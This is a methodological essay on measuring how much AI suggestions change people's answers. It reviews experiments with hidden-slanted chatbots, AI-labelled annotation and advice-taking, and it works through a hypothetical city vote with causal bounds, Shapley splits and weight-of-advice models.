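Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that spares them a hard choice and justify following it afterwards. Other explanations would also fit. The reasons were a few sentences ChatGPT wrote in December 2022, and better arguments might have had more effect. Most people also know the usual arguments about killing one person to save five, so they may have learned little from the reasons. Residents who have never thought about the vacant lot could learn more from an argument.

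The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the 43–59 point difference came from advice in favour of pushing the stranger and how much came from advice against it. Advice in favour probably had the larger effect, because most people in other studies say that pushing the stranger is wrong.

As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 1,269 people who could correctly identify the source and the advice afterwards. Of these, 681 had read advice in favour and 588 had read advice against. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times, so the exclusions probably removed more people from one group. People who ignored the advice may also have been worse at recalling it, and if so, removing them would make the content effect look larger. It is safer to exclude people only for something that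 happened before they saw the suggestion, or to report the results with and without the exclusions.

### Altering a whole conversation

A chatbot's suggestion may be spread over many messages. Researchers can't write these in advance because each one responds to the user, but they can randomise the model's instructions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, exchange between 3 and 20 messages with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first budget, discussed it with the model and then made a final one.

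Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who noticed the slant changed their allocations about as much as the others, although Fisher and colleagues point out that they didn't randomise who noticed.

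The unslanted model was a poor substitute for a group with no model. In another task, people gave their opinion on little-known political topics before and after a chat. On topics that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans moved in the liberal direction after chatting with the neutral model, and those who chatted with the liberal model moved no further. Comparing only those two groups would suggest that the liberal slant had no influence. Everyone used a model before giving a second opinion, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift after the neutral chat came from simply learning what the topic was.

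Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that randomising the instructions shows the effect of the instructions but not of the conversation that followed, because the participant helped to write it. Their example is a chatbot instructed to be rude. A therapist calms the exchange down, while an internet troll returns the insults and has a much ruder conversation, even though both were assigned to the same chatbot. Researchers who compare people by how rude their conversations were are therefore largely comparing trolls with therapists.

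The same thing could happen in the vote. Suppose 1,000 residents talk to a chatbot that has instructions to recommend the garden. After its first message, 400 of them object, and the chatbot gives way and praises the playground instead. Of these 400, 80% choose the playground, compared with 30% of the 600 who didn't object:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

To estimate the effect of giving way, researchers should compare the 50% for the whole group with the results for the groups with other instructions or none. They can't conclude that giving way added 50 points to the playground's share among the residents who objected, since those residents probably objected because they wanted the playground, and many would have voted for it whatever the chatbot wrote next.

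Researchers can study one moment in a conversation by branching the conversation at that point. For example, everyone talks to the same chatbot until the third message, which researchers randomly assign to recommend either the playground or the garden. The two groups' conversations are comparable up to that point, so the difference in their final answers is the effect of the third message and everything that follows from it. A resident who reads a case for the garden might ask about soil, and the chatbot would then discuss soil, so by the sixth message the two conversations may have little in common.

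Those later differences are part of the effect if the city wants to know what happens when a chatbot makes such a suggestion. If it wants the effect of the message alone, it has to ask for the resident's answer immediately after the message. Scripting the rest of the conversation would also keep the later messages the same, but they would often not respond to what the resident had written. To find out whether giving way changes votes, the organisers could wait until a resident objects and then randomly assign the chatbot to give way or repeat its case. The result would apply only to residents who object.

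A researcher can return a model to an earlier point and run it again, which is impossible with a person. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses this in a method called Turn Surgery. The researchers replace one of the assistant's earlier messages, replay the conversation and compare the final score with the original. They applied the method to conversations in which the model's performance had clearly declined, so the results don't describe conversations in general.

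*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrites a single message from the participant instead of the assistant's suggestion, keeps the history and the state of the task fixed, and records what the assistant does next. The assistant's next move shifted in the predicted direction for four models from three providers.

Replays of this kind show how a changed message affects the model, but not how a person would have continued. Simulated participants don't yet solve this problem. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors* also simulated whole participants with a language model, and the resulting conversations differed from those with real people.

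### Suggestions that people don't believe

A suggestion has to be something the assistant could have made. If the message recommends a garden but describes a different lot, residents may ignore it, and the study will underestimate their response to a sensible message. They may also start to distrust the assistant, which would weaken the effect of its suggestions on later questions. Adomavicius and colleagues limited one form of this problem by choosing only shows with predictions near the middle of the scale, so that raising or lowering a prediction by 1.5 points still gave a number between 1 and 5.

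Researchers can avoid writing messages themselves if the model sometimes recommends each option. Krügel and colleagues could use ChatGPT's own advice, because it had argued both for and against sacrificing one life when asked in slightly different words. The city's model recommends the garden about one time in ten, so the organisers would need around 200 samples to collect 20 messages recommending it. These might be less forceful than the model's messages for the playground. That is acceptable if the aim is to predict what happens in ordinary use, since residents would see the same weak messages. But if the aim is to compare the two recommendations on equal terms, independent raters should first check that the messages are about equally strong.

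When the model writes its suggestions live, it doesn't always follow hidden instructions. Jakesch and colleagues found that their assistant drifted towards the participant's view whenever the participant argued strongly for it, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even then, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. Without such ratings, a small effect might mean either that people resisted the suggestions or that the suggestions weren't very one-sided.

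### Deception and debriefing

Most of these experiments depend on concealing something from participants. Adomavicius and colleagues told viewers that a system had predicted a rating that no system had produced. Krügel and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's words to a moral advisor. Fisher and colleagues told participants that they would talk with AI models, but not that some of the models had a slant. The usual safeguard is a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they concealed and why. Fisher and colleagues also let people withdraw at that point, and nobody did.

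An explanation may not undo the influence, however. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the reported attitudes of people who learned about the bias after writing had still shifted as much as everyone else's. Researchers who have changed someone's view on the death penalty therefore can't assume that an explanatory paragraph at the end will change it back. They could also present the strongest case for the other side and measure the opinion again, or choose questions on which a temporary shift does little harm, such as how funny a joke is.

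The same finding suggests that some of the deception may be unnecessary. If a warning beforehand didn't reduce the shift, the city could tell residents at the start that the assistant's recommendation is chosen at random and still expect to see an effect. The evidence is a single experiment about a writing assistant, though, and people may take a random recommendation less seriously than a biased one. A small pilot could compare introductions with and without this disclosure.

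Altered suggestions shouldn't influence a real vote. If the city counted all three groups in the example, the playground would receive 600 + 900 + 450 = 1,950 of 3,000 votes, or 65%. Without a suggestion, 60% of residents would choose it, so the experiment would have moved the result by 5 points. The organisers should count only the votes of the group without suggestions, or ask about an imaginary lot instead.

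Participants may also guess the concealed purpose and try to give the researchers what they want. Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, and roughly 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. That figure is reassuring but not conclusive, since people may not admit to having guessed. The risk that participants guess is greater when each person sees many altered suggestions than when each sees only one.

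### From altered suggestions to ordinary ones

Altering the suggestion shows how much a model could change people's answers, which may be more than it ordinarily does. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strongly one-sided assistant to explore the potential for influence. An assistant that gave both sides of the argument would probably have moved people less.

When the effect is linear, researchers can estimate the effect of a smaller change in the suggestion. If joke ratings rise by 0.35 points for each point added to the predicted rating, a recommender system that typically predicts 0.4 points too high would raise them by about 0.14 points. Text has no such scale, and a message half as one-sided need not have half the effect.

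The effect of accurate predictions is harder to measure. In the television experiment, the average rating was the same with accurate predictions as with none, but the predictions could still have influenced individuals by pulling high ratings down and low ones up. If everyone who rated the jokes had moved 35% of the way from their own rating to the number on the screen, the spread of rating drift would have shrunk by 35%. Its standard deviation fell only 9%, from 1.07 with no prediction to 0.97 with an accurate one. The experiment with altered numbers may therefore overstate how much ordinary predictions changed people's ratings, or much of the spread may be noise that appears whatever number is on the screen. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. A study of ordinary suggestions should report the spread of answers as well as the average.

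The gap can be largest when an assistant adapts to its users. If the city's real assistant recommends the garden only to residents who already want it, the message that lowered support for the playground by 15 points in the experiment will change no votes. The experiment would correctly estimate the message's effect on a typical resident but not its effect in use.

The organisers can record what the assistant would have suggested to each resident before replacing it with a random suggestion. They can then report the effect of the garden message separately for the residents who would normally have received it. In this example, that effect would be zero, and the overall effect of −15 points would describe a service that the city doesn't run.

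## Working out how much agreement the model produced

An experiment with a no-suggestion group can show how much of people's agreement with a model would have occurred without the model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues hired 410 annotators for a labelling task with no answer key. The main part of the study used 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people read each excerpt and ticked which of 20 themes the speaker had mentioned, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. A theme counted as mentioned if at least three of the five ticked it.

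The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from an AI, or as coloured highlights on the answer options. The majority applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 chose when there were no suggestions and 81–87% when there were, depending on the display.

These are majority decisions, which can change much more than individual annotators' decisions do. Suppose each of five annotators independently applies a suggested label 45% of the time. At least three of them will then apply it 41% of the time. If each applies it 70% of the time, at least three will apply it 84% of the time. A 25-point rise among individuals would therefore appear as a 43-point rise in the majority decisions, so a study should report both.

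Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also applied) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model also applied):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model gives a theme to 10 excerpts, people give it to 8, and 6 excerpts are on both lists, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

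The suggestions would also have changed a reader's conclusions about the speakers. The control group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for health decisions. People who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common.

The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. A current model's labels might be closer to those people choose unaided, which would leave less room for influence, but people might also follow them more readily.

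### Why raters agree more with each other

Researchers who collect subjective labels often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. Suggestions can raise this agreement without improving anyone's understanding. In the playground vote, two residents picked at random from the no-suggestion group give the same answer with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

Two residents who haven't discussed the lot with each other but have both read the playground suggestion give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

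Agreement among raters is also a poor measure of influence. The garden suggestion lowered the playground's share by 15 points, yet two residents who both read it agree only 50.5% of the time, slightly less often than two who read nothing. Agreement fell because the suggestion moved a group with a clear majority closer to an even split.

In the control condition of the labelling study, all five annotators applied 8% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 38% in the condition with highlighted suggestions. Statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, don't remove this added agreement when the suggestions vary by excerpt, because the suggestions push raters towards the same labels on each excerpt separately. Schroeder and colleagues argue that higher agreement is reassuring only if the model's reading of each theme is more correct than people's, which is hard to establish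 when the task is subjective.

Researchers can measure the effect by giving different raters different suggestions. If the city randomly shows each resident one of the two messages, pairs who saw the same message will match 66% of the time on average, and pairs who saw opposite messages will match 46% of the time. The 20-point gap comes from the shared message.

### Agreement that saves work

People may accept a suggestion because rejecting it takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. All participants marked figures as correct or incorrect, but half also had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

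Participants who had to supply a value rejected fewer wrong figures. The effect was small and didn't lower accuracy, because they also rejected fewer right ones. They were correct 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other half, and a regression with controls found no clear difference. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this change in behaviour.

Acceptance also depended on how hard a mistake was to see. Participants caught 82% of the figures with misspelt digits but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through, although those views were not randomly assigned.

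All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their answers would have matched the supposed AI's figures anyway, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that a form's layout can produce agreement. If residents can accept the playground with one click but have to type a reason for choosing the garden, some will accept the playground because it's easier. Their agreement is induced, since it would not have occurred without the suggestion and its convenient button, but they haven't been persuaded. The city should make both answers equally easy to give.

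Inattention seems a less likely explanation in the labelling study. Compared with the control group, annotators who were given suggestions took longer per excerpt, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and failed about as many of the built-in comprehension checks. But those checks used the clearest excerpts, so they would have caught only people who were barely reading.

### Dividing the agreement in the vote

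Ninety per cent of residents who read the playground suggestion chose the playground. To work out how much of this agreement the suggestion produced, we assume for now that nobody moves away from a suggestion. A resident who would choose the playground when deciding alone would then also choose it after reading a case for it, and the same goes for the garden. This assumption leaves only four response types.

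| Response type | No suggestion | Playground suggestion | Garden suggestion | Share of residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always chooses the playground (Ana) | A | A | A | 45% |
| Always chooses the garden | B | B | B | 10% |
| Moved only by the playground suggestion (Tom) | B | A | B | 30% |
| Moved only by the garden suggestion (Chloe) | A | A | B | 15% |

The three group results give the share of each type. Only residents like Ana choose the playground after reading a case for the garden, and 45% did so. Only residents who always choose the garden choose it after reading a case for the playground, and 10% did so. Without a suggestion, 60% choose the playground. These are the residents like Ana and Chloe, so residents like Chloe are 60 − 45 = 15%. The remaining 30% are like Tom.

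In the group that read the playground suggestion, the agreement of Tom's type is induced. This type accounts for 30 of the 90 points of agreement, or 33%. If we know only that a resident read this suggestion and agreed with it, there is a one-in-three chance that the resident would otherwise have chosen the garden.

The other 60 points are coincident, but they include 15 from people like Chloe, who would have chosen the garden after reading a case for it. So half of those who agreed (45 of the 90 points) would have answered differently if the model had recommended the other option. We get 33% by comparing the suggestion with no suggestion, and 50% by comparing it with the opposite suggestion. A study that quotes either figure needs to say which comparison it made.

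### When some people move away from the suggestion

The assumption behind these figures may be wrong. Some residents dislike being told what to think, and an argument for the playground may remind others of the noise. Undecided residents could also violate the assumption by chance, since they might have picked the playground on one occasion and the garden on another, whatever they read.

Let c be the percentage of all residents who would choose the playground alone but choose the garden after reading the playground suggestion. Let q be the percentage who move the other way, which is the induced agreement. The playground starts at 60%, loses c and gains q, and ends at 90%:

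60 − c + q = 90, so q = 30 + c

If nobody moves away, c is 0 and q is 30. c can be at most 10, because only 10% of residents chose the garden after the suggestion. So q is between 30 and 40, and the induced share of the agreement is between 30/90 = 33% and 40/90 = 44%.

At the upper end, every resident who would have chosen the garden without the suggestion switched to the playground, and one in six of those who would have chosen the playground switched to the garden. That would be strange behaviour, but the group results alone can't rule it out. If residents' answers after the suggestion were unrelated to what they would have chosen without it, c would be 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the induced share would be 40%.

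Adding more residents would not narrow this range, because it arises from researchers seeing only one of each resident's potential answers. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), which derives limits of this kind for political messages, notes that statistical inference must account for both. With 1,000 residents in each group, sampling error adds roughly 3.5 points at each end, so a cautious report would put the induced share between 30% and 48%.

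The garden suggestion gives a much wider range. After reading it, 55% of residents chose the garden, compared with 40% who would have done so anyway. If the suggestion turned nobody against the garden, it induced 15 of the 55 percentage points, or 27% of the agreement. Without that assumption, the induced share could be as high as 100%, because all 400 residents who wanted the garden could have turned against it while 550 of the 600 who wanted the playground switched to the garden. The number of people who turned against a suggestion can't exceed the number who rejected it or the number who would have agreed with it unprompted, so the range is narrow only if one of these groups is small.

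The same calculation works for the Dane County trial. When the risk tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 51.6% after seeing it, so the induced share is between 16% and 100%. When the tool recommended release, the judge's agreement rose from 85.1% to 88.6%, so the share is between 4% and 17%. The two ranges differ more because of how often the judge agreed without seeing the recommendation than because of how persuasive each recommendation was. Sampling error is large enough that both lower bounds could be about zero.

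In the labelling study, the majority's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. If we count one majority decision per suggested label, GPT-4 induced between about half and three-quarters of the matching labels.

Recording people's answers before and after a suggestion can show that some moved away from it, but some of them may be people who would have changed their answers anyway. In the earlier example with two rounds of voting, fewer residents switched their votes away from the playground after reading a case for it (20) than after reading nothing (60).

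### Principal strata and probabilities of causation

Statisticians call response types principal strata when they are defined by people's potential answers or outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County data, starts from a judge's potential decisions in each case with and without the risk score. Its monotonicity assumption is that the judge's decision affects the arrested person's later behaviour in only one direction, not that the judge never moves away from the score. Anyone who borrows a monotonicity assumption from that literature should check which effect it restricts.

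Computer scientists reached the same bounds by asking when an event counts as the cause of another. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give sharp bounds for three quantities, meaning bounds that no analysis can tighten without more data or assumptions. The quantities correspond to three questions about the playground suggestion:

| Quantity | Question in the vote | If nobody moves away | Without that assumption |
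| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of necessity | Of those who read the suggestion and chose the playground, how many would otherwise have chosen the garden? | 33% | 33–44% |
| Probability of sufficiency | Of those who read nothing and chose the garden, how many would have chosen the playground after reading it? | 75% | 75–100% |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Of all residents, how many choose the garden without it and the playground with it? | 30% | 30–40% |

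The induced share of agreement is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl also show that figures calculated on the assumption that nobody moves away are still valid lower limits when some people do. An organiser who doubts the assumption can therefore report that at least 33% of the agreement was induced.

The experiment can narrow the share of residents whom the suggestion would move to 30–40% mainly because it assigned residents at random. Suppose the city had only a log, in which half of the residents had chosen to open the playground suggestion. Of those, 90% voted for the playground, and of the rest, 60% did. These are the same percentages as in the experiment, but the residents who opened the suggestion may have wanted a playground already. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the limits for such data. The share whom the suggestion would move is at least zero,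 and at most the share who opened it and agreed plus the share who didn't open it and disagreed, which is 45% + 20% = 65%.

A log can still help narrow the bounds when combined with an experiment. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, studies by how much, and *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states formulas that use both sources. Suppose the city runs the experiment and also lets a comparable group decide whether to open the playground suggestion, and only 55% of that group choose the playground. Each of them answered either as they would alone or as they would after reading. If nobody moved away from the suggestion, everyone who wanted the playground alone would have chosen it either way, so at least 60% would have chosen it. At least 5% of residents must therefore have moved away, which means c is at least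 5, q is at least 35, and the induced share is at least 39%. This assumes that a message has the same effect on people who choose to read it as on people assigned to read it.

### Seventy-five per cent of the available votes

Economists and political scientists call the 75% in the table the persuasion rate. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) describes it as the share of people who would take an action after a persuasive message, among those who would not take it otherwise. Forty per cent of residents would have chosen the garden on their own, and the playground suggestion moved 30 of those 40 percentage points.

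*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls this the forward rate and contrasts it with a backward rate, which divides the same 30 points by the 90% who gave the desired answer. The backward rate is the induced share, 33%. Both depend on what the paper calls a no-backlash condition, which is the assumption that nobody moves away. In the vote, the two suggestions compare as follows:

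| Suggestion | Change in the vote | Forward rate | Backward rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | 30 points | 75% | 33% |
| Garden | 15 points | 25% | 27% |

The playground suggestion moved twice as many people as the garden suggestion. Its success rate was three times as high, because only 40% of residents could be won over to the playground, compared with 60% for the garden. Yet the two induced shares are almost the same. A company could quote the playground suggestion's 75% success rate to advertise its assistant's influence, or the 33% induced share to play it down.

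None of these figures measures the model's share of the decision. The forward rate measures how residents who wanted the garden responded, and the backward rate measures how many of those who agreed did so because of the suggestion. Agreement from a resident like Tom required both the suggestion and his readiness to follow it, and neither rate shows how much each contributed.

### A Shapley split

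The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit when several parties cooperate. Each party's share is the average change in the result when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With a person and a model, there are two orders.

The calculation requires results for each side alone, both together, and neither. Residents alone give the playground 60%, and residents with the playground suggestion give it 90%. If the city ignored the residents and followed the suggestion, the playground would get 100%. One option for the result with neither side is a coin toss, which gives 50%.

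The residents raise the playground's share from 50% to 60% if they join first and lower it from 100% to 90% if they join second, so their average contribution is zero. The suggestion adds 50 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 40. It therefore gets all of the credit for the 40 points above the coin toss.

Now let the zero point be no votes for the playground at all. The residents add 60 points if they join first and still take away 10 if they join second, so their average is 25. The suggestion's average is (100 + 30) / 2 = 65. The residents' share is now 25/90, or 28%. It changes again if "the model alone" means the model's own choices over repeated samples, which favour the playground 90% of the time:

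| Result when nobody takes part | Residents' share if the model alone gives 100% | Residents' share if the model alone gives 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss (50%) | 0% | 12.5% |
| No votes for the playground (0%) | 28% | 33% |

The residents are the same in all four cells. The 0% doesn't mean that their wishes were irrelevant, because the suggestion would have changed nobody's choice if all of them had been as firm as the 10% who always choose the garden.

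The split can also depend on which option the organiser counts. Suppose the zero point is no votes and the model always picks the playground. If the organiser counts votes for the garden instead of the playground, the residents get 250% of the credit and the model gets −150%, because the model reduced the number of garden votes. A Shapley split is reasonable when the parties have agreed on a zero point in advance, as business partners might when they divide a profit. In a joint judgment, there is usually no agreed answer to what the result would be if neither side took part.

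### Lewontin's argument about interacting causes

In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more general objection to such shares. Biologists often divided the variation in a trait into a part due to genes and a part due to environments, then treated these parts as a measure of how much each one causes the trait. As *Diversity and its causes* explains, Lewontin replied that the division depends on which genes and environments are present in the sampled population.

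His argument applies whenever the effect of one cause depends on another. Take the 40% of residents who would choose the garden alone. If nobody moves away from a suggestion, three-quarters of them are like Tom and switch to the playground after reading a case for it. The other quarter never switch. Whether one of these residents votes for the playground depends on two things, the resident's type and whether the resident sees the suggestion. A standard analysis of variance divides the differences in their votes as follows:

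| Share who see the playground suggestion | Due to the resident's type | Due to the suggestion | Due to the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If half of these residents see the suggestion, it seems to account for most of the variation in their votes. If all of them see it, it seems to account for none, because there is no longer any difference in what they saw, even though this is when it changes the most votes. Each resident would respond the same way in all three rows, which differ only in how many residents the city decided to show the suggestion to.

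*A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives an example in which a gene variant and an exposure affect an outcome only when they occur together. If 30% of people have the variant and 70% have the exposure, the variant accounts for 2.56% of the variation in the outcome, the exposure for 0.47%, and their combination for another 1.10%. By the same formulas, swapping the two frequencies would swap the first two percentages.

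The shares depend on which population is used as the standard. Lewontin considered several, including one in which all combinations are equally common and one that matches the population's actual living conditions. For the vote, the first would show the suggestion to half of the residents, and the second would follow the assistant's normal use. Both choices are defensible. According to *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, Lewontin and his collaborators concluded that variation can't truly be partitioned among causes that interact in this way.

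Others find the division useful within limits. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease* compares genes and environment to the length and width of a rectangle. It makes no sense to say that one rectangle's area is mainly due to its length. But among rectangles with similar widths and very different lengths, most of the differences in area come from length. Similarly, a city can report how much of the variation in its votes was associated with the suggestion, provided it says how many residents saw each message. That figure describes one vote under one policy and can't be applied to a city with a different policy.

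### Information that comes from the person

Another group of measures starts from the finished text. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, consider a person who gives a model some input, x, and receives a text, y. They ask how much less surprising the text becomes once one knows the input. The surprise, or self-information, of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write it:

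I(y) = −log p(y)

With the person's input, this becomes I(y | x) = −log p(y | x). The difference, I(x, y), is the information that the text shares with the input, and the human contribution is

I(x, y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Suppose a model would write a certain sentence unprompted about once in 1,024 attempts, which is 10 bits of surprise. After reading a person's notes, it writes the sentence once in four attempts, which is 2 bits. The notes account for 8 of the 10 bits, so the human contribution is 80%.

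Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and the abstracts of papers and patents. They had models polish a full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or just a subject. As expected, the measured human contribution fell as the models were given less to work from. In two real chatbot conversations, the score was 92.86% for a request to edit a text and 16.14% for a creative writing request. A chatbot's probabilities may not be public, so the researchers used a second model's probabilities for these conversations. The expected order also held in their tests of such substitutes.

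The researchers also asked people which example in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. The researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the hardest comparisons. People agreed with the measure on 95.93% of the pairs, which supports the measure's ranking of examples but not the percentages it assigns to them.

The measure describes how far a person's input makes a model's output predictable, but not where that input came from. A resident who copies an argument for the garden from one chatbot and asks another to polish it would get a high score. Xie and colleagues warn that informational contribution isn't the same as creativity or originality, and that the measure doesn't establish authorship.

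It also measures contribution in the wrong direction for the vote, where the model supplies the text and the resident supplies the answer. One could apply it to the model's recommendation, but the results are erratic for a one-word answer. The model recommends the playground 90% of the time without input from the resident. If she mentions her grandchildren and this raises the figure to 95%, a recommendation of the playground counts as 51% human. If she instead mentions her allergies to rubber surfaces and the figure falls to 80%, the same recommendation counts as −112% human. Neither percentage shows whether the recommendation changed her vote.

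### Weights on each source of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can extend the fitted weight of advice to several sources, so that the final answer is a weighted average of the person's first answer and each piece of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does this with two sources. Its 69 participants, students on a university course, played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. After making a first forecast, they saw one number from an "enterprise AI" and another from a "personal AI", and then made a final forecast. The researchers had chosen both numbers in advance. The best-fitting formula was

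final forecast = 0.35 × first forecast + 0.37 × enterprise AI + 0.28 × personal AI

A participant who starts at 400 and sees 800 and 600 would end at 604. The weights, 35% for the person and 65% for the two AIs combined, describe where final forecasts tended to fall between the three numbers, assuming one set of weights fits everybody. They don't measure how much of the judgment came from the person or the AIs.

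That assumption is rough. When the researchers used the weights to predict final forecasts in a later part of the game, the predictions missed what participants entered by 30 units on average, while the participants' forecasts missed the true outcomes by only 25. The weights also apply only when the advice is on the screen. When participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's number, they obtained it in 20–51% of rounds, depending on the length of the code and the time allowed, so its effective weight was zero in the other rounds.

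The result also depends on the method of averaging. In rounds with only the enterprise AI, the fitted weight was 0.65, while averaging each participant's own weights gave 0.38. The fit gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, so people probably moved proportionally further in those rounds. The method also changes which source ranks higher. A human expert had a lower weight than the enterprise AI in the fit (0.55 against 0.65) but a higher one in the average (0.44 against 0.38), although the differences between the averages were not significant.

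Every round in the main game included advice, so there was no group that forecast twice without it to show how much of each weight came from participants reconsidering on their own. For example, a participant who forecasts 400, receives advice of 800 and revises to 600 has a weight of 0.5. If she would have revised to 500 without the advice, half of that weight came from her own reconsideration.

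## Testing whether the final answer is the person's own

On his own, Tom would have chosen the garden, but he chose the playground after reading a message arguing for it. Even if the city could learn both answers, it wouldn't know which to count as his. The message may have reminded him that his niece has nowhere to play. He may have had no view and taken the option the message named. Or he may still have wanted the garden but felt awkward going against the suggestion. H and J(A) are the same in all three cases, so an experiment that measures the suggestion's influence can't distinguish them. The city also needs a standard for what makes an answer Tom's own, and people who study preferences disagree about that.

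### Three standards

One view takes the unaided answer, H, as the standard. This has advantages for a public vote, because nobody who writes or configures the assistant can change H, and the organisers can measure it without judging anyone's reasons. However, this standard counts a useful reminder about a niece as interference, just like social pressure. H is also free only of the model's influence, since the map, the photographs and the order of the options still affect it.

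Another view is that people often form a preference while answering, so there is no earlier one to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues review the evidence for this. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may prefer A to B in a direct choice and still value B more highly on a numerical scale. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with high numbers offered more, so the overall level of their prices was partly arbitrary, but most people still priced the better of two similar products higher.

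The political scientist John Zaller described how this could happen. People hold many considerations about an issue and answer from the ones that come to mind. On his account, H and J(A) are two samples from the same person, and the suggestion changed which considerations Tom sampled. Some answers can still be better than others. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who picks one option over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that researchers can measure. Zaller's account also fits some residents less well. Someone who has campaigned for a community garden for two years has a prior view that a message could displace.

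On the third view, an answer is Tom's own if he endorses it after reflection, knowing how he came to it. This explains why the reminder about his niece seems acceptable and the awkwardness doesn't. But he reflects after reading the suggestion, and people may approve of whatever answer they have been led to.

An experiment can partly test whether the final answer is the person's own. The city could have both suggestion groups reflect in the same way and then vote again. Before reflection, the content effect was 45 points. If it fell to 5, the answers would no longer depend much on which message residents had been randomly assigned. If it stayed at 45 and everyone said they were happy with their vote, the city couldn't use their endorsement to decide which answer to prefer, because many residents would have been just as happy with the opposite one.

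The right standard depends on what the answer is for. A city counting votes has good reason to start from voters' unaided answers, since it has to protect the result from whoever controls the assistant. A person who asks for advice about her own garden presumably wants an answer she endorses, even if she wouldn't have reached it alone.

### Whether following advice is a bias

Researchers often describe movement towards an AI's answer as anchoring bias. The economist Jason Collins objects in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025) that the classic anchors carry no information. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the correct answer,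 so any influence it had on the guesses was an error.

Collins contrasts this with a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that confirmed it. In the test, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. In a second experiment, people with AI advice did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong and better when it was right. The researchers took the worse performance as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided those errors only by ignoring advice they had every reason to trust.

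The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a worker thinks a student has a 70% chance of passing, and an AI with 85% accuracy predicts a fail. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the worker's own evidence, the odds of a pass become

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.41

which is a probability of about 29%. The worker should now predict a fail. She should keep her own answer only if she was more than 85% sure of it.

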